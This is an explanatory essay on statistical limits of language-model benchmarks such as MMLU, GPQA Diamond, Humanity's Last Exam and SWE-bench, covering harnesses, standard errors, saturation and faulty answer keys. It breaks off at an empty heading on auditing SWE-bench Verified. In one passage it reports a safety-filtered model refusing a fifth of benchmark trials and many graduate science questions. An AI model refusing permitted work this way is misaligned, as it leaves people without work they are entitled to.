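# Why standard benchmarks fail to separate the best language models, and what expert-written, adversarial and private tests add

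## What does a benchmark score say about a language model?

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers, companies and governments use to compare language models. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that was the standard benchmark for several years. Others cover graduate-level science, software engineering or office work. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

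Frontier models score within a few points of each other on several public benchmarks, while people who work with them describe clear differences. In response, test makers have asked experts to write harder questions, kept only questions that current models get wrong, and withheld questions from publication. To judge whether these tests separate the models better, we need to know how a score is produced.

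### One question, from prompt to score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Five questions per subject serve as worked examples, 1,540 are for tuning, and 14,079 make up the test, with at least 100 in each subject.

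Each question, called an item, has a text, four options and an entry in the answer key, which is the list of reference answers. In one item from high school mathematics, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30.

The prompt opens with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about the subject follow. It then gives up to five solved examples, the new question with its options, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns probabilities to the next token. In a step called answer extraction, the testing program compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the most likely letter as the model's answer. The correct answer is C, since 42 baps equal 70 yaps and 70 yaps equal 40 daps. The model gets a point if C is its most likely letter.

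A good deal of information drops out here. A model that puts 99% on C earns the same point as one that puts 28% on C and 24% on each of the others. Nor does the point separate working from luck. Someone who guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the floor of the test is 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 43.9%, which on this assumption means that it knew about a quarter of the answers. (The assumption is crude, because a model that can rule out two options guesses better than a blind one.)

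The overall score is the share of correct answers across all test items, so subjects with more items count for more. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, but its results in the four broad groups of subjects average 44.2% if each group counts equally. A single item changes the overall score by about 0.007 of a percentage point, so a one-point lead is about 141 questions. GPT-3's overall score combines very different results, such as 69% on US foreign policy and 26%, practically chance, on college chemistry.

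Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level performance at about 89.8% without giving the test to a group of experts. They used the 95th-percentile score of human test-takers where one had been published for the original exam, and an educated guess where it had not.

### The harness

A benchmark's harness consists of the prompt, the solved examples, the rule for extracting answers, the grading code, and any tools or limit on attempts. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the model stays the same. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, tried 24 prompt styles and found that MMLU scores shifted by 4 to 5 points. Most leading models at the time scored between 86% and 87%, so rewording the prompt could change their ranking.

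MMLU-Pro, by Wang and colleagues, is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. The model first writes out its reasoning. A program then searches the reply for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, tries a second pattern if that fails, and picks an option at random if both fail. A model that solves the problem but words its answer in a way neither pattern matches has roughly a one-in-ten chance of credit. Reasoning first raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 19% on MMLU-Pro, but Wang and colleagues found that it hurts performance on MMLU.

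The harness matters at least as much when a model has to act over many steps. In Terminal-Bench, a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. When Anthropic switched Claude Opus 4.8 to a different harness on version 2.1 of the test, its score rose from 74.6 to 82.7, according to Research & Development World. Safeguards can also lower a score. The same outlet reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, the numbers set during training, but Fable has stricter protections against misuse. Fable refused on 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials and scored 84.3, while Mythos scored 88.0.

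On science questions, refusals can affect a score more than anything else. The newsletter article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. The score was 93.18% when a second model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures a pair of models and the second a product with its safety filter on, so neither quite measures the ability of Fable 5 alone. Leaderboards have started to include such settings in entry names. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives the full label on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* as "Max, Default Fallback", meaning the highest effort setting and a substitute model for refusals.

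A benchmark report should also state how many attempts the model had at each item. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of items a model gets right on a single attempt. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solves 88.0% of a reverse-engineering benchmark on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, goes from 55.9% to 68.7%. Comparing Astra's 99.2% with Sol's 55.9% would overstate the single-attempt gap by about eleven points. OpenAI's main tables also give each model's maximum score at any effort setting, which is a sensible way to show what the model can do but a poor guide to what a customer gets by default.

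### Aggregate scores

Many people never look at individual tests and go by an aggregate score, which averages results over many items, subjects or benchmarks. MMLU's total is one example, and the Intelligence Index is a more elaborate one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the index as nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

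The people who build an index choose how much each test counts, and their choices affect the total. A set of 40 physics problems counts for 10% of the index, and so does a set of 1,000 general questions. One physics problem can therefore move the total by a quarter of a point, 25 times as much as one general question. The tests are also scored in different ways: some are pass or fail, one produces a rating from pairwise comparisons of finished work, and one rewards a model for not making things up. Changing the mix of tests also makes it hard to compare scores over time. OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November after newer tests were added, puts the same model level with one that scores 57.

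### What the scores are for

People use benchmark scores for several purposes, which place conflicting demands on a test. Tracking progress over years requires the same items under the same conditions, with room for scores to rise. Choosing a model for a job requires items that resemble the job, as well as information about price and speed. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 at its highest setting cost an average of $26.54 and took 44 minutes per index task, so someone who wants a quick reply may sensibly choose a lower-ranked model.

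Third, AI companies use benchmark scores to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities, and others for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These tests are meant to measure the most a model could do in the wrong hands, so OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests on GPT-6 Astra with the production safeguards off, whereas a customer would want results for the model as sold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score is strong evidence of a dangerous skill, but it cannot show whether a later model is more capable. Some of the flaws may also have been described in the training data, which could have raised the score, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the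 previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

A high MMLU score is still good evidence of broad academic competence, but it is not evidence that a model matches the frontier. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares models from India with the global leaders using published scores. Sarvam-105B, the strongest Indian model in the survey, scores 90.6% on MMLU. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, it scores 11.2% and Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%, both with tools.

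### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

As scores on MMLU rose, researchers published harder exams. MMLU-Pro dropped many easy questions and added answer options. GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists in those fields. Most developers report scores on its Diamond subset, which keeps 198 of the questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these are the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

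For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in over a hundred subjects and kept only those that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Most questions require a short exact answer, which removes most of the benefit of guessing. A language model grades the answers, so equivalent forms such as "0.5" and "1/2" can both be marked correct.

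| Test | Year | Items | Format | Best score at release | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 15,908 | Four options | 48.9% (UnifiedQA) | Above 90%; no current frontier figure |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 12,032 | Up to ten options | 72.6% (GPT-4o) | 91.6% (Claude Opus 5) |
| GPQA Diamond | 2024 | 198 | Four options | 39% (GPT-4) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500 public | 24% multiple choice, the rest short exact answers; about 14% include an image | 8.0% (o1); 13.4% on text-only items (o3-mini) | 60.9% without tools, 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) |

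The recent figures were reported by the developers themselves. I took them from OpenAI's announcement, Agarwal and Jain's survey and, for Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the software company Vellum's copy of Anthropic's table. In the last row, 60.9% is the fairer figure to compare with 2025, because the early models had no tools. Even without tools, the best models went from failing more than 85% of the items at the start of 2025 to failing about 39% by the autumn of 2026.

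The leading developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores, so there is no current figure for frontier models. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra contain dozens of benchmarks but not MMLU, and Agarwal and Jain found no MMLU score for any of the four frontier models in their survey. They note that a developer may leave a test out because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove that the test has stopped working. GPQA Diamond seems to be next. According to Research & Development World, Anthropic calls it saturated, meaning that the top models have similar scores near the maximum, and plans to drop it from its reports. Artificial Analysis already lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests.

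### Close totals, different models

OpenAI's tables show that models can score almost the same on one benchmark and far apart on another. Six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points, or about three questions. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing work, Astra scores 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. The two are also close on the Intelligence Index, a broader average, where OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9. But on a test of automating office software, Astra completes 41.4% of the tasks and Sol 18.1%.

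User reports fit the totals no better. A week after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major release, judged it not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and worse for editing (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Fable scores six points higher than Opus on the November index. He would still pick Fable without hesitation for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier ones, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure. Two models can therefore nearly tie on both an exam and an index while one does nearly three times as well as the other at a particular kind of work, and an experienced user may still prefer the model with the lower total.

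## When can a benchmark no longer tell the best models apart?

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond by about three questions out of 198. With a different 198 questions of the same kind, Sol might have come out ahead. A benchmark stops separating the best models when the gaps between their scores are no larger than the choice of questions would produce by chance.

### The standard error of a score

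*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across similar questions "generalized accuracy". A claim that one model is better at science is about generalized accuracy, which benchmark accuracy only estimates.

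Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a randomly drawn item correctly. The item yields 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). If the items are independent their variances add, so the number of correct answers among *n* items has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get a score divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of this. Since nobody knows *p*, the observed score *s* takes its place:

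SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

If two models score 94% and 91% on GPQA Diamond, or 186 and 180 correct answers, their standard errors are 1.7 and 2.0 points. The variances of independent scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.7² + 2.0²), about 2.6 points. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 5.2 points, which happens one time in twenty when the models are equally good. The 3-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. On a test the size of MMLU, with 14,079 items, the same two scores would be nearly ten standard errors apart.

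### Comparing the models item by item

The calculation so far would suit two models that had sat different exams. These two sat the same one, and a paired comparison makes use of that. Suppose the stronger model solves 10 items that the other misses, and misses 4 that the other solves. The net lead is still six items, or 3 points. With *b* wins and *c* losses, the standard error of the gap is

√(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²)/*n*)

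which comes to 1.9 points here, down from 2.6. Pairing helps because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The gap is now 1.6 standard errors, which is closer but still not significant. An exact calculation is less generous. If the models were equally good, each of the 14 disagreements would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 4 comes up 18% of the time. A six-item lead would pass the 5% test only if the stronger model won six items and lost none.

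The 184 items on which the models agree do not show which is better. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem in a 406-item test on Indian financial regulation, taken by twelve models. An item that *k* of the twelve solve separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 possible pairs of models. That is 36 pairs if half the models solve it, 11 if only one fails, and none if all succeed. A third of the items accounted for 68.9% of the test's power to separate models. As models improve, they all solve more of the same items, until a 198-item test compares the leaders on only a dozen or so.

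Pairing requires item-level results, but published tables usually give only totals. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests the paired standard error of a gap is close to the ordinary standard error of a single score. In the example above, this rule gives a standard error between 1.7 and 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 from the item count. A reader who knows only the totals can therefore calculate √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) and check whether the gap is more than twice that. For GPQA Diamond scores near 93%, this requires a gap of about 3.6 points, or seven items.

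The six frontier models in OpenAI's table for GPQA Diamond score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The widest gap, 3.4 points, is only 1.5 unpaired standard errors. Under Wang's rule, it is between 1.8 and 2.4 standard errors, which is borderline significant. Because it is the largest of fifteen pairwise gaps, the threshold for significance should also be stricter than usual. The 92.6% score is presumably an average of several runs, since 92.6% of 198 items is 183.3, and averaging would shrink the error somewhat. The other gaps in the table are too small to support a ranking.

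### How many items would settle it?

A useful test should also catch a real difference when there is one. The probability that it does so is its power, and 80% is a common target. The observed gap has to clear 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the bar, or 2.8 in all. Setting the true gap *δ* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of items gives

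*n* = 2.8² × 2*s*(1 − *s*)/*δ*²

For a 2-point gap near 93%, this is 7.85 × 0.130/0.0004, or about 2,500 items. A paired comparison needs about 1,400 if the models disagree on 7% of the items, as in the example. A 1-point gap needs four times as many. Miller calculates that a 3-point gap on a test of more mixed difficulty needs 969 items, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so an unpaired comparison of two models' scores can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. If one model scores 93%, another would need a perfect score to be reliably distinguished as better.

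As a score approaches 100%, its standard error shrinks, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. A score *s* on *n* questions is √(*n*(1 − *s*)/*s*) standard errors below 100%.

| Score | Standard error, 198 items | Room above the score, in standard errors | Standard error, 14,079 items | Room above the score, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 points | 14 | 0.42 points | 119 |
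| 80% | 2.8 points | 7 | 0.34 points | 59 |
| 93% | 1.8 points | 3.9 | 0.22 points | 33 |
| 98% | 1.0 points | 2.0 | 0.12 points | 17 |

A small test therefore stops separating the best models well before they reach 100%, while a large one can keep separating them for much longer if its answer key is right.

### Items that come in families

The formula assumes that items are independent, but in many tests they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this with Anthropic's models, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths questions in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

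In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small open model on repeated sets of 100 grade-school maths problems generated from templates. When each set used 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the model's scores was 2.7 points. When each set used ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary formula gave error bars of about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates its "95%" intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

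The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per source and *ρ* measures how strongly results from the same source agree. *ρ* was about 0.74 for the maths templates. Qiu found a typical value of about 0.03 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, so sharing a source matters much less there. Even so, 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random.

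### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Wang separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. The total variance is the sum of the two. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise.

Prediction noise is often the larger of the two kinds of noise, so averaging can help a lot. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. In an unpaired comparison of single runs, a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller calculates that, on a test with 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, collecting ten answers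 per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

For tasks with many steps, a single run can be misleading. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 attempts by three models and finds that pass@1 varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A developer can therefore gain a few points by reporting the best of several runs, without improving the model. The spread between runs is also only part of the error, because repeating the same tasks doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for treating this spread as the whole error.

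Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, doesn't eliminate the variation between runs. In the agent experiments, the standard deviation between runs still exceeded 1.5 points at temperature zero. Miller advises against lowering it because doing so can increase the variance between questions. On a true/false test where a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every other into a certain failure. This stops the answers from varying but triples the variance between questions, which more runs can't reduce. For tests that a model answers with a single letter, Miller prefers to score the probability the model gives to the correct letter. This removes prediction noise entirely and keeps information that ordinary grading discards, but it doesn't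 work for a model that reasons before it answers.

Changing the prompt can also move an MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, as the MMLU-Pro team found. The standard error of an MMLU score near 86% is only 0.3 points. Adding questions would reduce the standard error but not the prompt effect, so for a large test the testing setup is the bigger concern. If a prompt helps two models equally, the effect cancels when they are compared, but it may help one more than the other. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the same point about small gaps in general, and cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

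### Where the normal approximation fails

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred items are too small for this approximation. In simulations where they knew the true accuracy, these 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

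The usual standard error formula fails most clearly near a perfect score. If a model solves all 15 problems on a paper from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score *s* is 1, so *s*(1 − *s*) and the standard error are both zero, as if its ability were known exactly. The Wilson interval, an older formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 80% to 100%. For 196 correct answers out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, the usual interval extends to an impossible 100.4%, while the Wilson interval runs from 96.4% to 99.7%.

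They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and then update that assumption with the results. This approach directly gives the probability that one model is better than another, which is what most people want to know. For the models at 94% and 91%, without pairing, that probability is about 87%. This is a reasonable basis for choosing a model today, but a weak one for announcing a new leader. Miller considers the central limit theorem adequate for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it usually is. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests, so there is little need to judge whether a given test is large enough.

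### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the test allows. If they are indistinguishable but still far from that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. A conference presentation by Akhtar and Reuel (2026) gives the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. The definition doesn't include human performance, since models can all pass the human level and still differ from one another.

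To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark and divide the gap between the first and the fifth by its standard error. They call the result *R* and compute an index, exp(−*R*²). If the five scores are identical, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, and an index of at least 0.9 counts as very high, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.3.

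Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using an "effective" number of items, √*n*, instead of the actual number, *n*. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to keep the largest from dominating the results.

The choice between √*n* and *n* can reverse the conclusion. Consider a test of 14,000 items, about the size of MMLU, on which the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%. Under the √*n* rule, it counts as having 118 items. The standard error of the gap is then 3.7 points, *R* is 0.54 and the index is 0.75, so the test is highly saturated. With the ordinary *n*, the standard error is 0.34 points, *R* is 5.9 and the index is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the test easily separates the two models.

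The table shows the same exercise for six real benchmarks, using leaderboard scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. LiveBench is a mixed test that is updated regularly.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index with √*n* | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with *n* |
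|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.8 points | 0.88 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | Below 0.001 |
| Hypothetical test, 92% and 90% | 14,000 | 2.0 points | 0.75 | 5.9 | Near 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | Near 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | Near 0 |

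(Akhtar and colleagues list GPQA Diamond with 564 items, which would make its index 0.80. The table uses the correct 198.)

Neither version of the index works as a significance test. With the ordinary *n*, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond score low on it, although their gaps of 1.4 standard errors are not significant. With √*n*, even the 11-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.2 standard errors, so its top five models would count as equals by the usual 1.96 rule, yet Akhtar and colleagues describe that benchmark as separating models well. The index is better read as a ranking of benchmarks from more to less compressed. Their sensitivity check supports this reading. Switching from √*n* to *n* leaves the order of the 60 benchmarks largely intact (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same category.

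For 14,000 items, √*n* inflates the standard error elevenfold. That seems too much for a rough allowance for items that resemble one another, since the largest inflation that Miller found from related items was threefold. Error that comes from the prompt doesn't depend on the number of items, so it should be added as a separate term rather than approximated with √*n*, even though differences between prompts on MMLU happen to be about as large as the inflated error of 3.7 points.

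Sampling error alone is therefore no reason to call MMLU saturated. If two frontier models scored 92% and 90% under the same harness, the gap would very probably reappear on another 14,000 questions of the same kind. There are better reasons to discount such a gap: a change of prompt can move scores by more than 2 points, some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, and a 2-point lead on exam questions may make no difference to anyone's work. High scores alone don't show that MMLU has become less able to separate models, although Agarwal and Jain draw that conclusion from several frontier models passing 90%. Checking whether it still separates the leading models would require their current scores from one harness, which developers no longer publish.

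### How common is saturation, and what goes with it?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them taken from major developers' reports. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The count of 29 depends on √*n* and also includes benchmarks that have stagnated. The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index value in the table although its best models scored only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated.

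Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression with all the factors. The number of citations made no clear difference once age was accounted for, and neither did the choice between multiple-choice and open answers. The comparison of public with private tests included only four private ones. Age could matter because developers tune their models to familiar tests, because test questions leak into training data, or because models have had longer to improve, but the data can't separate these explanations.

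The other consistent predictor was test size, with larger tests less saturated. Part of this result comes from the formula for the index. For the earlier scores of 92% and 90%, the index is 0.75 with 14,000 items and 0.97 with 198. A regression of the index on test size would find a link even if size had no effect on the scores. Making tests larger is still sound advice because it reduces the standard error, but that would be true without any survey of benchmarks.

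A fairer check would be whether the raw gap between top models depends on test size. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) has a suitable measure, the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. This measure would suit the check because its formula does not include test size, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a small spread is real or due to chance.

The evidence that expert curation slows saturation is suggestive at best. At similar ages, expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, had resisted saturation for years. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and expert-made tests are often harder too, so the benefit may come from difficulty. Expert-made benchmarks can still saturate. Akhtar and colleagues classify MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond as expert-made, and both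 are highly saturated on their index.

Each of these results describes one set of models at one time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that as of March 2026 the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, less than one standard error, but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. By the autumn, the six models in OpenAI's table were within 3.4 points of each other on GPQA Diamond. The two groups were chosen differently, but a benchmark can go from useful to nearly useless for comparing the best models within a year, and still work well for smaller or older ones.

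Even an item that every leading model solves may provide some information about their capabilities, because the models reach the answer in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has a judge compare pairs of correct transcripts and uses the verdicts to predict the models' capabilities. These predictions beat the baseline for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, but the advantage shrank as the researchers restricted the comparison to items that more of the strongest models had solved. Wang makes a similar argument from statistics. A long agentic task is expensive to run and produces only a pass or fail, so if tests keep getting smaller and harder, each task will have to provide more information.

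### When saturation is good news

If a test properly covers a well-defined skill, a cluster of scores near the top means that the models have learned it. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself and may reflect real mastery. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Everyone is meant to pass, so the test can be good without ranking the drivers. Similarly, if a company wants a model to extract dates from invoices and several do it almost perfectly on a large, realistic sample, it can choose among them by price and speed.

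A saturated test can mislead people into thinking a broader question has been settled. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, since it creates false confidence, and they warn that lists of benchmarks written into regulation may go stale faster than regulators can update them. On MATH-500, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, but some of that success may reflect memory rather than mastery of competition mathematics, because Akhtar and colleagues also record contamination as a known problem with the test. Each model missed between four and nine problems, too few to rank the models, and the scores don't show whether those problems are hard or have the wrong answer in the key.

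## Are the last missing points the model's errors or the test's?

A model can lose points for correct answers if the answer key has mistakes. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could earn by always being right.

If a share *e* of the items has a wrong answer in the key, the ceiling is 1 − *e*. A real model solves a share *a* of the sound items, and on a share *m* of the faulty ones it happens to give the wrong answer that the key wants. Its score is

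(1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

Suppose *e*, the share of questions with wrong answer keys, is 6.5%. A model that solves 98% of the other questions and matches 10% of the wrong keys scores 92.3%. One that solves 96% and matches 45% scores 92.7%, so it ranks higher despite solving fewer of the questions with correct keys. A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author, or because the key was in its training data. Adding questions from the same source doesn't help, because the share with wrong keys stays the same.

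### MMLU's answer key

The 6.5% is close to the measured rate of faulty questions in MMLU. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts re-checked 100 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects, tracing them to their original source where they could. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions in this set, called MMLU-Redux, were faulty. Adjusted for the subjects' different sizes, the estimate for the whole test is lower, at 6.49%, or about 900 of the 14,079 test questions.

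Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. The answer key was wrong for 33 of them, 14 were unclear, and 4 had more than one right answer. Many of the wrong keys probably arose when the questions were copied from a textbook. In formal logic, the answer key for one item lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. The experts did not always agree on which questions were faulty, so the error rate is an estimate.

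Models sometimes get credit on faulty questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on virology overall and 91% on the sound questions, so it earned credit on roughly a third of the faulty ones. A model can often work out what an unclear question meant, and if two options are right, it may pick the one in the answer key. MMLU's ceiling is therefore somewhat above 93.5%.

Gema and colleagues found that removing the faulty questions changed the rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first. But only 43 sound questions remained. All ten models in the comparison answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly, and Llama led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one question. The change is a good reason to doubt the old ranking, but scores this close provide almost no support for the new one.

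Their largest example, GPT-4's fall from 91% to 43% in human sexuality, must have another cause. Dropping faulty questions could produce that fall only if about 84% of the subject's questions were faulty. A difference in how the test was run, such as GPT-4 refusing to discuss sex, is more likely.

In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the answer key. That is plausible, but some of the faulty questions were only unclear, so a model could still have worked out the right answer.

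### How hidden tests grade code

SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, grades code by running tests on it, not by comparing it with a list of answers. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub have already dealt with. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs tests that the model was not given, and the patch has to pass all of them. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

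The programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, and other correct fixes may fail them. A test that is too strict rejects correct work, while one that is too lax accepts incomplete work. If a share *q* of a model's patches is correct, and the tests reject a share *r* of the correct patches and accept a share *w* of the wrong ones, the score is

*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*w*

The noise ceiling is 1 − *r*. Lax tests don't change it, but they raise the scores of models that make mistakes.

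OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept. Largely because of this screening, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5 to 10% of the remaining tasks had flaws.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

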